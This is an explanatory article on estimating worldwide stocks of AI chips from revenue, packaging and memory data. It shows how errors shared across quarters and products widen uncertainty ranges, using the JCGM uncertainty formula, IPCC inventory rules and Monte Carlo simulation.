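# Correlated errors in estimates of AI chip stocks

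## How AI chip stocks are estimated

AI chips are processors that companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design for training and running AI models. An AI chip stock is the total number or computing capacity of the chips that exist at a given date, or that a particular country or company holds. Nobody publishes a full count. Chip companies report their revenue every quarter, but they rarely say how many chips they sold, and buyers rarely say how many they own. Researchers therefore estimate the number from other figures and give an uncertainty range. Many of those figures come from the same company statements or the same few analysts, so when one figure is wrong, several others tend to be wrong too. A range calculated as if the errors were independent will usually be too narrow.

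Counting machines one by one captures only a small share of AI computing capacity. The catalogue of known AI supercomputers in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. That percentage comes from comparing the catalogue's total with public estimates of chip production and sales, so it also depends on an estimate of total capacity.

Many people need estimates of AI chip stocks. Forecasters of AI progress build on them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the world stock would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. Export-control officials, who decide which chips may go to China, want to know how many chips China has and can make. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025, while Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public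 databases on AI chips, estimated about 800,000. Epoch suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely inside China. Policy institutes also use chip counts in their arguments. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cited about 250,000 Nvidia H200 chips intended for Chinese customers when it wrote about pressure on the chip supply. Anyone drafting a treaty to cap or monitor computing capacity also needs an estimate, because inspectors cannot notice missing chips without some idea of how many there should be.

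### What belongs in a stock

The bookkeeping is simple to write down:

stock = past sales − retirements + transfers in − transfers out

Transfers between countries, including resale and smuggling, cancel out in a global estimate but can greatly affect a national one. Epoch AI's researchers used customs records to derive the national shares on its *AI chips* page. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes.

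In practice, most published "stocks" are cumulative sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most of the figures below, does not subtract retired chips. Epoch's reasoning is that chips last several years and sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total. In its January 2026 table, 2022 sales are less than 2 percent of cumulative sales through the end of 2025. Ignoring retirements would cause larger errors if growth stopped, for example under a treaty cap.

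Sold chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter.

Researchers usually add up different chips in H100-equivalents, often written H100e. The H100 was Nvidia's flagship and the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert a stock of another chip, researchers divide that chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits) by the H100's rate of 1,979 trillion per second, then multiply by the number of chips. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion per second, so one Trainium2 is about 0.66 H100e. One Google TPU v7 is about 2.3 H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*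 substitutes the 16-bit rate.

A total in H100-equivalents adds up the chips' peak arithmetic performance as specified on paper. Real performance also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by an index that includes both, while plain 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Three routes to a count

Estimators can start from money, from packaging or from memory. The figures in the examples here are only for illustration.

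The revenue route divides what a company earned from a chip by its average selling price, meaning revenue per unit sold:

$10 billion ÷ $25,000 per chip = 400,000 chips

The packaging method starts with factory capacity. An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins these parts in a process called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), and the industry measures its capacity in wafers. Yield is the share of finished chips that work.

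10,000 CoWoS wafers × 16 chips per wafer × 90% yield = 144,000 chips

The memory route divides the supply of HBM by the amount in each chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and its successor, the H200, has 141, so the answer depends heavily on which chip the memory went into:

80 million GB ÷ 80 GB per chip = 1 million H100s (or about 567,000 H200s)

Each method has one fairly reliable input and at least one uncertain one. Revenue comes from audited accounts, but prices are private and vary by customer. Estimates based on packaging and memory often depend on analysts' reports of how much capacity each chip designer has reserved. In February 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used CoWoS packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would make about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. The methods also count chips at different stages, since chips are packaged before they are shipped and shipped before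 they are installed. Epoch AI maintains a separate dataset on wafers, packaging and memory, but it estimates sales for Nvidia, the largest seller, from revenue.

### The standard example: Epoch AI's Nvidia model

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the sales dataset, though Epoch AI has since revised the methods. Nvidia's chips make up over 60 percent of the capacity in the dataset, so most of the capacity estimate comes from the Nvidia model.

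Estimates of AI chip stocks begin with reported revenue. Nvidia publishes sales for its Data Center division and splits them into Compute, which is mostly chips and servers, and Networking, which is cables and switches. Compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year, $102.3 billion the year after, and $111.0 billion in the first three quarters of the following year. A little of this revenue comes from software and cloud rental, so Epoch treats 95 to 99 percent of it as hardware.

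Epoch then splits sales by chip generation. Nvidia does not consistently break sales down by chip, so Epoch relies mostly on vendor guidance, meaning what a company tells investors about its past or expected sales, product mix and margins. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper (which includes the H100), in the quarter ending January 2025. In the next quarter, Blackwell made up "nearly 70%" of Compute revenue. Where there is no guidance, Epoch simplifies by grouping the H100 and H200 together and setting sales of a lesser chip, the L40, to zero.

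Prices are the weakest part of the estimates. In 2024 CNBC reported analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 for an H100, while the *Financial Times* cited an estimate of $20,000 to $23,000 from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Some of the spread arises because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, which bring in more revenue per chip. Epoch weighs such reports and uses a good deal of judgement to settle on a range. For Blackwell's B200, the evidence pointed to $35,000 to $40,000, but the researchers extended this to $33,000 to $42,000, which they called "a somewhat unprincipled widening".

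The table below lists Epoch's price ranges for the main Nvidia chips, with the capacity of each chip calculated from Epoch's unit and H100e figures. The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules.

| Chip | Price range | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.32 |
| H100 and H200, sold in 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | 1 |
| H20, sold in 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.15 |
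| B200 | $33,000–42,000 | 2.5 |
| B300 | $38,000–49,000 | 2.5 |

Dividing revenue by the price per chip then gives the number of chips sold. For the $11 billion Blackwell figure above, a price of $37,000, roughly the middle of the B200 range, gives about 297,000 chips. The ends of the range give 262,000 and 333,000. Nvidia's fiscal quarters do not match calendar quarters, so Epoch spreads sales evenly over time. About nine of the fiscal quarter's thirteen weeks fell in 2024, which puts about 206,000 of the chips in the last calendar quarter of that year. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* table lists 201,198 B200s for that calendar quarter, with a range from 171,886 to 234,850. At about 2.5 H100e per B200, that is 508,333 H100e.

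A billion dollars of 2024 Hopper sales is about 35,000 H100e, while a billion dollars of B200 sales is about 68,000. An analyst who assigns revenue to the wrong chip generation can therefore get capacity badly wrong even if total revenue is correct.

Epoch has less information about other companies. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch estimates Google's share of Broadcom's AI revenue and divides it by an estimated price per chip, based on the cost of the dies, memory and packaging plus Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch considers any margin from 50 to 65 percent plausible, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make could sell for between $2,000 and about $2,860. For Huawei, Epoch mostly reconciles other analysts' counts. Sellers rarely disclose unit figures, though the Chinese designer Cambricon publishes them in its annual report, and Nvidia and Amazon have disclosed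 totals for a few products.

### Current totals and their ranges

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release of Epoch AI's sales data to 8 January 2026. The headline total was then more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI now estimates cumulative sales of about 20 million by the end of 2025, with over 10 million of those sold in 2025. At least part of the increase comes from later sales rather than corrections, because the January figures for Nvidia stopped in October. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of the end-2025 total to Nvidia.

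Epoch AI last updated the database on 24 November 2026, and it estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026. Across all the companies it tracks, Epoch finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that rate holds for all of 2026, sales for the year will be at least 25 million H100e, and the cumulative total will pass 45 million around the end of December. The 45 million figure is extrapolated from Epoch's growth rate, not published by Epoch.

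Epoch AI gives 90% intervals where it can. In most of them the top is about twice the bottom, or roughly a factor of 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate, but the width varies a lot with the evidence. For Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025, the January table estimates 541,067 chips, with a range of 460,762 to 637,915, so the top is 1.4 times the bottom. The top is 3.3 times the bottom for Google's TPU v7 in the same quarter and more than four times the bottom for AMD's MI325X. Epoch warns readers in the notes on Huawei's rows not to take the ranges "too literally". Amazon's rows had no ranges.

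Each of these ranges covers one chip in one quarter, so producing a range for the world total means combining dozens of them with statistical methods.

### Spread, correlation and the 90% interval

Suppose five people quote prices for the same chip: $22,000, $24,000, $26,000, $28,000 and $30,000. The average is $26,000, and the quotes differ from it by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 thousand dollars. The variance is the average of the squares of these differences, which is 8. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 2.8, or $2,800, and is roughly how far a typical quote lies from the average. It is easier to interpret than the variance because it is in dollars, but the variance is easier to calculate with because the variances of unrelated errors can be added together.

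Correlation (rho, ρ) measures how closely two errors move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, they rise and fall in exact proportion. At 0, a high value of one gives no reason to expect the other to be high or low. Some errors in chip counts are negatively correlated. For example, Nvidia's total revenue is known, so an analyst who attributes $1 billion too much to Hopper must attribute $1 billion too little to other products.

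Errors in prices and chip counts are usually proportional. A price may be a fifth too high or too low, but it cannot fall below zero. The lognormal distribution, in which a number's logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve, suits such quantities. Under it, an estimate is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor. Its midpoint is the geometric mean of the low and high ends of the range. For the 2024 Hopper price, that is the square root of 25,000 × 32,000, or about $28,300.

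A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which in a normal distribution are 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean. Epoch's intervals typically extend a factor of 1.5 in each direction from the central estimate. This corresponds to a standard deviation of ln(1.5) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.25 on the logarithmic scale, or an error of about 25 percent.

### Shared error and own error

Suppose a company earned $30 billion from a chip that it sold for $30,000 on average, so it sold 1 million chips. Five analysts try to estimate how many it sold. They estimate the revenue separately and get $28, $29, $30, $31 and $33 billion. All five use a price of $25,000, because they read it in the same newspaper article.

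The five analysts' counts are 1.12, 1.16, 1.20, 1.24 and 1.32 million, with an average of about 1.21 million. Each analyst made a separate error about revenue, and these errors nearly cancel in the average, so the mean revenue estimate of $30.2 billion is very close to the truth. All five made the same error about the price, so averaging does not reduce it, and neither would adding twenty more analysts who had read the same article. Because the five appear to agree, someone who judged the uncertainty by the spread of their answers would say the count lies between 1.12 and 1.32 million, but the true figure is outside that range.

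Estimates can share errors even when nobody copies anyone else's work. Epoch uses one price range for every Hopper chip Nvidia sold in 2024, so if that range is too high, its counts for all four quarters are too low. Epoch also derived its B300 price by adding 10 to 20 percent to its B200 price, so any error in the B200 price carries over to the B300 price.

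## Calculating a total's uncertainty by formula when errors are shared

Laboratories use a standard manual to work out the uncertainty of a quantity calculated from several measured ones. It is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008). Its main formula combines the standard deviation of each input with the correlation between each pair of inputs, and it also works for chip counts.

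A quantity is "uncertain by 20 percent" if its standard deviation is a fifth of the estimate.

### The formula

Suppose a result y depends on two inputs. If the first input is wrong by a small amount e₁, the result is wrong by about c₁e₁. The sensitivity c₁ is the change in y when the first input rises by one unit (in calculus, the partial derivative). The second input works the same way, so:

error in y ≈ c₁e₁ + c₂e₂

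Squaring both sides gives:

(error in y)² ≈ c₁²e₁² + c₂²e₂² + 2c₁c₂e₁e₂

Nobody knows the errors themselves, so the next step is to average over the values they might take. The average of e₁² is the variance of the first input, u₁². The average of the product e₁e₂ is called the covariance, and it equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, ρu₁u₂. The variance of the result is therefore:

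u² = c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + 2c₁c₂ρu₁u₂

With more inputs, each input adds a squared term and each pair adds a term like the last one. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and only the squared terms remain. A positive correlation makes the result more uncertain if increases in the two inputs move the result in the same direction, and less uncertain if they move it in opposite directions.

The formula is exact for sums, however large the errors are. For other calculations, it approximates a curve with a straight line, so it works well only if the curve is nearly straight across the range of plausible inputs. It also assumes that the errors average zero, so an analyst who knows that a price is too high should correct the price rather than widen the range. The formula gives a standard deviation, and converting that back into a 90% interval requires a further assumption about the shape of the distribution.

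A price error that is the same in every quarter is a single fixed number, but its value is unknown. JCGM treats probability as a degree of belief, so the error still has a standard deviation.

### Sums: eight quarters of sales

Suppose a company sold about 100,000 chips in each of eight quarters, for a total of 800,000, and each quarterly figure is uncertain by 20 percent, or 20,000 chips. In units of a thousand chips, each quarter has a variance of 20² = 400, so the eight variances add up to 3,200. Eight quarters also form 28 pairs, and each pair adds 2 × ρ × 400 to the total's variance, where ρ is the correlation between the two quarters' errors.

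If the errors are independent, the pairs add nothing to the variance, which is 3,200 (in thousands of chips, squared), and the standard deviation is about 57,000 chips. At a correlation of 0.5, the pairs add 11,200, which makes the variance 14,400 and the standard deviation 120,000 chips. If a single price error affects all eight quarters, the correlation is 1, the variance is 25,600 and the standard deviation is 160,000 chips.

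| Correlation between quarters | Uncertainty of the total | 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 707,000–893,000 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 603,000–997,000 |
| 1 | 20% | 537,000–1,063,000 |

Even a weak correlation matters, because there are so many pairs. At a correlation of 0.1, the total is already uncertain by 9 percent. For n equal parts, each uncertain by r, the general result is:

uncertainty of the total = r × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

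Only the second term under the root shrinks as n grows. At a correlation of 0.5, the total for forty quarters would still be uncertain by 14 percent, compared with 3 percent if the errors were independent. Having unequal sales across quarters changes the uncertainty only slightly. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, the uncertainty for eight quarters with independent errors would rise from 7 to 8 percent, because the latest quarters would make up more of the total.

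JCGM gives a similar example with ten resistors. A laboratory calibrates each one against the same 1,000-ohm standard, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and then connects them in series. The correct uncertainty for their total resistance is 1 ohm. Treating the ten calibrations as independent would give 0.32 ohm.

The correlation itself depends on how much of the error is shared. If each figure has a shared error with standard deviation s and an own error with standard deviation o, then:

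ρ = s² ÷ (s² + o²)

For the resistors, the shared error comes from the standard, and the independent error comes from comparing each resistor with it. If the two errors are equally large, the correlation is 0.5. If the comparison is ten times more precise than the standard, the correlation is 0.99. If each quarterly chip count is uncertain by 20 percent, with shared and independent errors of about 14 percent each, the errors in any two quarters have a correlation of 0.5. In the total for eight quarters, the independent error falls to 5 percent while the shared error stays at 14 percent, so the combined uncertainty is again 15 percent.

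Analysts rarely know the correlation. The JCGM manual lets them set a covariance to zero if they have "insufficient information" to evaluate it. Zero is a bad default for chip totals because it gives the narrowest possible range when the errors can only be unrelated or positively correlated. An analyst who knew less about the sources would therefore publish a total that looked more precise. The manual also warns against ignoring significant correlations and lists a shared reference value as a common cause of them. An analyst's price that several estimates reuse is a shared reference value.

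### Products and quotients

For products it is easier to work in percentages. If y is the product of two inputs with percentage uncertainties r₁ and r₂, then:

r² = r₁² + r₂² + 2ρr₁r₂

The packaging route multiplies the number of CoWoS wafers by the number of chips per wafer. If the wafer count is uncertain by 15 percent and the chips per wafer by 8 percent, the chip count is uncertain by 17 percent when the errors are independent and by 23 percent when they have a correlation of 1. The errors would move in opposite directions if an analyst started from a trusted chip count and chose the two inputs to match it, because a wafer figure that was too high would have to be offset by a chips-per-wafer figure that was too low. At a correlation of −1, the chip count would be uncertain by only 7 percent.

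Epoch AI's price for Nvidia's B300 is also a product, the B200 price times a markup of 10 to 20 percent. Epoch AI combined the two "with no correlation" between them, which is reasonable because the evidence for the markup is largely separate. The B200 price range of $33,000 to $42,000 gives an uncertainty of about 7.3 percent, and the markup adds about 2.6 percent, so the B300 price is uncertain by 7.8 percent. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the B200 price, so the errors in the two chips' prices have a correlation of about 0.94. Adding up B200 and B300 sales as if their price errors were independent therefore gives a range that is too narrow.

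In a quotient the sign of the last term changes:

r² = r₁² + r₂² − 2ρr₁r₂

Shared errors partly cancel in a growth estimate, because growth is this year's sales divided by last year's. If both figures are uncertain by 20 percent, the growth factor is uncertain by 28 percent when the errors are independent, by 20 percent at a correlation of 0.5, and not at all at a correlation of 1. For example, if an analyst's price is a fifth too high in both years, both counts are too low by the same factor, and the growth rate is still right. An estimate can therefore be a good measure of how fast the number of chips is growing even if it is a poor measure of how many exist.

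### Parts of a known total

Suppose Nvidia reports $30 billion of revenue for a quarter, and an analyst assigns $18 billion to Hopper and $12 billion to Blackwell, give or take $2 billion. Because the total is fixed, the two errors have a correlation of −1. The variance of the sum, in squared billions of dollars, is:

2² + 2² − 2 × 2 × 2 = 0

The total is known exactly, even though neither part is. Treating the errors as independent would wrongly give the total an uncertainty of $2.8 billion. Epoch AI suspects offsetting errors of this kind in its own model, whose Hopper count was somewhat above Nvidia's figure and whose Blackwell count was below it.

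The errors cancel less completely once the analyst converts dollars into chips. At the prices in Epoch's model, a billion dollars buys about 35,000 Hopper chips or 27,000 B200s. If the analyst assigns Hopper $2 billion that belongs to the B200, the estimate gains 70,000 Hopper chips and loses 54,000 B200s, so the total number of chips is only 16,000 too high. In computing capacity, the same mistake adds 70,000 H100-equivalents and removes 136,000, so the total is 66,000 too low, or about 5 percent of the quarter's capacity. Independent errors of the same size would have given an error of 11 percent.

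The negative correlations are weaker when there are more than two parts. If n equally uncertain parts add up to a fixed total, and every pair has the same correlation, that correlation must be −1/(n − 1). For four chip types it is −1/3. Epoch's model of Google's TPUs applies the fixed-total constraint by drawing a random share for each version and then rescaling the shares to add up to 100 percent.

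National greenhouse gas inventories have the same problem. In *Uncertainties*, a chapter of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) guidelines, Frey, Penman and colleagues (2006) describe a country that estimates household fuel use by subtracting transport, industrial and commercial use from national consumption. The household figure may be very uncertain even if the national one is good. They suggest assigning the uncertainty to the better-known total where possible.

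### The IPCC's rule for errors that persist across years

Inventory compilers calculate most emissions by multiplying activity data, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, which is the amount of gas released per unit of activity. Countries report each year's total and the change since a base year, so compilers need to know which errors persist from one year to the next.

By default, Frey and colleagues assume that errors in emission factors are fully correlated between two years, because compilers usually apply the same factor to both. They assume that errors in activity data are independent, because agencies collect new data each year.

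To apply the rule, a compiler calculates two sensitivities for each category of emissions. Type A is the change in the national trend, in percentage points, if the category's emissions are 1 percent higher in both years. Type B is the change if they are 1 percent higher in the later year only. The compiler multiplies Type A by the uncertainty of the emission factor, and Type B by the uncertainty of the activity data and by √2, because an independent error can occur in either year. The category's contribution to the uncertainty of the trend is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two products. Compilers may reverse the rule where national circumstances call for it.

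In a chip count, price corresponds to the emission factor and reported revenue to the activity data. Suppose sales rise from 100,000 to 250,000 chips, with prices uncertain by 10 percent and revenue by 3 percent. The table compares the IPCC's default with the assumption that price errors, like revenue errors, are independent.

| Price errors in the two years | Uncertainty of the two-year total | Uncertainty of the growth factor |
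|---|---|---|
| Fully correlated (IPCC default) | 10% | 4% |
| Independent | 8% | 15% |

The choice makes a modest difference to the total and a very large one to growth. The analogy is good for the quarters within a year, since Epoch uses one Hopper price range for all of 2024, but weaker in other respects.

Chip prices change more than most emission factors do, because they depend on scarcity and bargaining, while the carbon in a given fuel depends mostly on chemistry. Epoch AI uses $27,000 to $35,000 for Hopper chips sold in 2023, $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025. When technology changes between two years, Frey and colleagues advise using separate emission factors with a lower correlation or none. But some of the price error probably carries over, because Epoch raised both the 2024 and 2025 ranges for the same two reasons: possible server revenue and a statement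 by Nvidia's chief executive about total sales. The right correlation between years is therefore somewhere between 0 and 1. If each year in the eight-quarter example has one price error that affects all four of its quarters, the total is uncertain by 14 percent when the two years' errors are independent, 17 percent when their correlation is 0.5, and 20 percent when it is 1.

Revenue errors aren't fully independent either. In a later update to the guidelines, *Uncertainties* (Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) points out that the same people usually collect activity data by the same process every year, so a systematic error stays about the same. Nvidia's audited revenue is accurate as accounting, but Epoch has to turn it into revenue from particular chips, and it makes the same assumptions about software revenue and the L40 every quarter. Any errors in those assumptions are probably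 small, but they don't average out over time.

Products also share errors. Paciornik and colleagues warn that categories can be highly correlated if their data come from one source or their emission factors share a parameter, and recommend merging categories that are fully correlated. By that advice, an analyst using the formula should treat the B200 and B300 almost as one product.

Frey and colleagues' √2 factor also relies on the assumption that emissions in the later year are not too different from those in the base year. But Blackwell went from almost no sales to most of Nvidia's sales within about a year. A product with no sales in the base year has no base-year error, so multiplying by √2 overstates the effect of its error.

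A shared error is worth modelling only if the dependency is strong and the inputs have a large effect on the result. Frey and colleagues cite an inventory of toxic air pollutants in which treating emission factors from the same source as dependent rather than independent made no difference to the overall uncertainty. For today's world total of AI chips, a shared error in Blackwell prices matters a great deal, while one in A100 prices has hardly any effect. When the correlation is unclear, an analyst can calculate the total's uncertainty once with independent errors and once with fully correlated ones. For the eight quarters, the uncertainty is 7 percent if the errors are independent and 20 percent if they are fully correlated, a gap wide enough to justify more work on the correlation.

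### Where the straight-line formula fails

Suppose a company earned exactly $12 billion from a chip whose price has a 90% interval of $20,000 to $40,000. The linear formula starts from the middle of the range, $30,000, at which the company would have sold 400,000 chips. The interval extends a third above and below that price, so the formula gives 400,000 chips plus or minus a third, or 267,000 to 533,000.

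Dividing by the two ends of the price range gives the correct interval:

$12 billion ÷ $40,000 = 300,000 chips

$12 billion ÷ $20,000 = 600,000 chips

Both ends of the linear range are too low. If the price follows a lognormal distribution, the true count has a 14 percent chance of being above 533,000, rather than the intended 5 percent, and only about a 1 percent chance of being below 267,000. The range still contains the true count about 85 percent of the time, close to the intended 90 percent, but when the true count falls outside the range, it is nearly always above it. This bias toward underestimating would be a serious problem for someone looking for undeclared chips.

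JCGM gives extra terms for the formula when a calculation is far from linear. Here they raise the standard deviation from about 20 to 23 percent, but a single standard deviation still can't describe a lopsided range.

The IPCC's rule of thumb is that the linear method works reasonably well when the standard deviation is below 30 percent of the mean. The price in this example is well below that limit. However, Frey and colleagues state the rule for products and say that it does not apply to division, which is how we get from revenue to chips. JCGM's version covers division, but only as an approximation for small errors.

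The linear method can misstate the range in real inventories. For the United Kingdom's 2003 emissions, Frey and colleagues report a linear range of plus or minus 17 percent. A simulation put the range at 6 percent below to 17 percent above the estimate, so the linear method matched the upper bound but put the lower bound 11 percentage points too low. For Finland the two methods nearly agreed, with plus or minus 16 percent from the linear method and 14 percent below to 15 percent above from the simulation.

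Taking logarithms solves the problem for a single quotient, because the logarithm of a chip count is the logarithm of revenue minus the logarithm of price, and the formula is exact for sums and differences. In the $12 billion example, the central price becomes the geometric mean, about $28,300, which gives 424,000 chips. Multiplying and dividing that count by √2 gives 600,000 and 300,000, the correct ends of the range.

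But a chip stock is a sum of many such quotients, and the logarithm of a sum does not split up this way. Analysts can use the linear formula for a quick check and to see which shared errors matter most, but they need simulation to handle wide price ranges and partial correlations.

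## Simulating a chip stock with shared errors

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the chip count from those values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the count is. The analyst still has to decide which errors are correlated. An analyst who draws two inputs separately is assuming that their errors are independent, even if they never considered the question.

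### The algorithm

This example uses the Hopper chips that Nvidia sold in 2024. Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists 551,000, 649,000, 791,000 and 681,000 for the four quarters, or 2.67 million in all. At Epoch's central price of $28,300 per chip, quarterly revenue was about $15.6, $18.4, $22.4 and $19.3 billion.

The top of each quarterly range in the table is about 1.38 times the bottom, while the top of the price range is only 1.28 times the bottom. Other errors, such as those in splitting revenue between chips, must account for the extra width. An uncertainty of about 6 percent in each quarter's revenue would be enough.

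A simplified simulation then works as follows:

1. Give each uncertain input a distribution. The price is lognormal with a 90% interval of $25,000 to $32,000, so it is uncertain by 7.5 percent. Each quarter's revenue is lognormal and uncertain by 6 percent.
2. Draw a random value for each input. For the price, draw a number z from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and calculate $28,300 × e^(0.075z). If z is −1, the price is about $26,200.
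3. Divide each quarter's revenue by its price and add up the four counts.
4. Save the total and return to step 2, until there are, say, 10,000 totals.
5. Sort the totals. The 500th from the bottom and the 500th from the top are the ends of the 90% interval, and the middle one is the median.

Shared errors enter the simulation at step 2. Suppose the analyst draws one price for the whole year and z is −1. All four quarters then use $26,200, and with revenue at its central value the total is 2.88 million chips. If the analyst instead draws a new price each quarter, z might be −1, 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The chip counts for the first and last quarters are then too high and those for the middle two too low, so the total is 2.66 million, almost exactly the central figure.

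### One price for the year or one for each quarter

With enough draws, the ends of the simulated range settle at the values below. The formula's figures use the same uncertainties.

| Price draws | Simulated 90% interval | Formula's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A new price each quarter | 2.48–2.90 million | 2.46–2.88 million |
| One price for the year | 2.34–3.06 million | 2.32–3.03 million |

In this example, sharing the price makes the range about 1.7 times as wide, which matters far more than the choice of method. Switching from the formula to the simulation moves the ends of the range by less than 30,000 chips, because the price range is narrow enough for a straight line to be a good approximation.

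More draws reduce sampling noise but don't fix a missing correlation. The noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of draws. When prices are drawn separately, it typically puts the low end of the range off by about 25,000 chips with 100 draws, 2,500 with 10,000 and 250 with a million. But if Nvidia's true price differed from the estimate by the same factor all year, the low end is also about 130,000 chips too high, however many draws are used.

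It is unclear which kind of draw Epoch AI's Nvidia model uses. The written methodology gives a price range for each year but not how often the model draws from it. Epoch AI publishes the code as notebooks in a repository called ai-chip-counts.

Epoch AI's published ranges are weak evidence that it used the same randomly drawn price across fiscal quarters. All the B200s in the last calendar quarter of 2024 came from a single Nvidia fiscal quarter, while the second calendar quarter of 2025 overlaps two. If Epoch drew a new price for each fiscal quarter, the errors should partly cancel in the 2025 figure and make its range narrower. The range hardly narrows, since its top is 1.37 times its bottom for the 2024 quarter and 1.36 times for the 2025 quarter. The evidence is weak because the same thing would happen if Epoch calculated a range for each fiscal quarter first and then spread the ends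 of the ranges over calendar quarters.

Anyone adding up the published quarterly ranges also has to decide how far their errors are shared. Adding the four low ends and the four high ends gives a range of 2.28 to 3.14 million Hoppers for 2024. This method assumes that all the errors, including those in revenue, are fully shared across quarters.

Reused inputs also matter when comparing owners. Epoch AI warns in its *AI Chip Owners* database that two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is implausible that the company with the lower estimate owns more. It estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned 0.95 to 1.58 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips and Meta owned 1.42 to 2.37 million. Both ranges include the error in the estimate of Nvidia's total sales. If that total is higher than estimated, both companies probably own more than estimated, so Google is less likely to be ahead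 than the overlap suggests. An analyst could estimate how likely by comparing the two companies within each draw.

### Errors that are only partly shared

Many errors fall between the two extremes. Epoch AI estimated how many 3-nanometre wafers, TSMC's most advanced, the company shipped in each quarter of 2025 by dividing its revenue from them by a fixed price of $20,000 per wafer. The four estimates were 13, 6, 11 and 4 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's. Epoch thinks the fixed price may be one reason. If SemiAnalysis's counts are right, Epoch's estimates share an error of about 8.5 percent, and each quarter's error differs from that by up to 4.5 percentage points.

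The simplest way to simulate this is with a common shock plus individual variation:

error in quarter t = s × Z + o × Zₜ

The analyst draws Z once per repetition and a separate Zₜ for each quarter, all from the standard normal distribution. s is the size of the shared error, and o is the size of each quarter's own error. For the Hopper price, setting both to 5.3 percent keeps the total uncertainty at 7.5 percent and gives a correlation of 0.5 between quarters. The 90% interval for 2024 is then 2.40 to 2.99 million chips. Setting o to zero is equivalent to drawing a single price for the year, and setting s to zero is equivalent to drawing a separate price for each quarter.

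This version assumes that every pair of quarters is equally correlated. Where that is unrealistic, an analyst can add more shocks, such as one for each year or one for each source of information. A chip-smuggling model discussed later uses yearly shocks. The advantage of shocks is that each one represents a specific claim people can argue about, such as "SemiAnalysis's Hopper price is too low".

#### A correlation matrix

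An analyst can also specify the correlation between every pair of inputs directly, in a table called a correlation matrix. For two inputs, the computer draws two independent normal numbers, z₁ and z₂, and replaces the second with:

ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × z₂

The result still has a standard deviation of 1, but its correlation with z₁ is now ρ. Cholesky decomposition extends this to any number of inputs.

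A correlation matrix can describe more complicated patterns than one common shock, including negative correlations. But it needs a number for every pair of prices, which means 6 for four prices and 780 for forty. These numbers also have to be consistent with each other. If two prices each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, for example, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. Analysts who fill in the matrix pair by pair can easily end up with one that no set of real errors could have.

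Epoch AI specifies a few correlations in its models of AI developers. For instance, it draws Anthropic's cloud spending in 2024 and 2025 with a correlation of 0.5, which looks like a judgement rather than a measurement. It draws Google's stocks of Nvidia chips and TPUs independently, while acknowledging that their errors could be positively or negatively correlated. The simulated total is 4.98 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 4.25 to 5.85 million. The width of that range depends a good deal on the correlation, which nobody has measured. At a correlation of 1, the ends of the Nvidia and TPU ranges add up, which gives 4.02 to 6.13 million. At −1, the range would be roughly 4.6 to 5.4 million.

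#### Reordering the draws

In 1982 the statisticians Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover proposed a method that adds correlation after the values have come out of the random-number generator. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 draws of the Hopper price and 10,000 of the TPU price. The method leaves every value as it is and changes only which ones appear together:

1. Make a helper column of 10,000 normally distributed numbers for each input, and transform the columns so that they have the desired correlation.
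2. Reorder the Hopper prices so that the highest price is in the row with the highest number in its helper column, the second highest price is in the row with the second highest number, and so on.
3. Do the same for the TPU prices with their own helper column.

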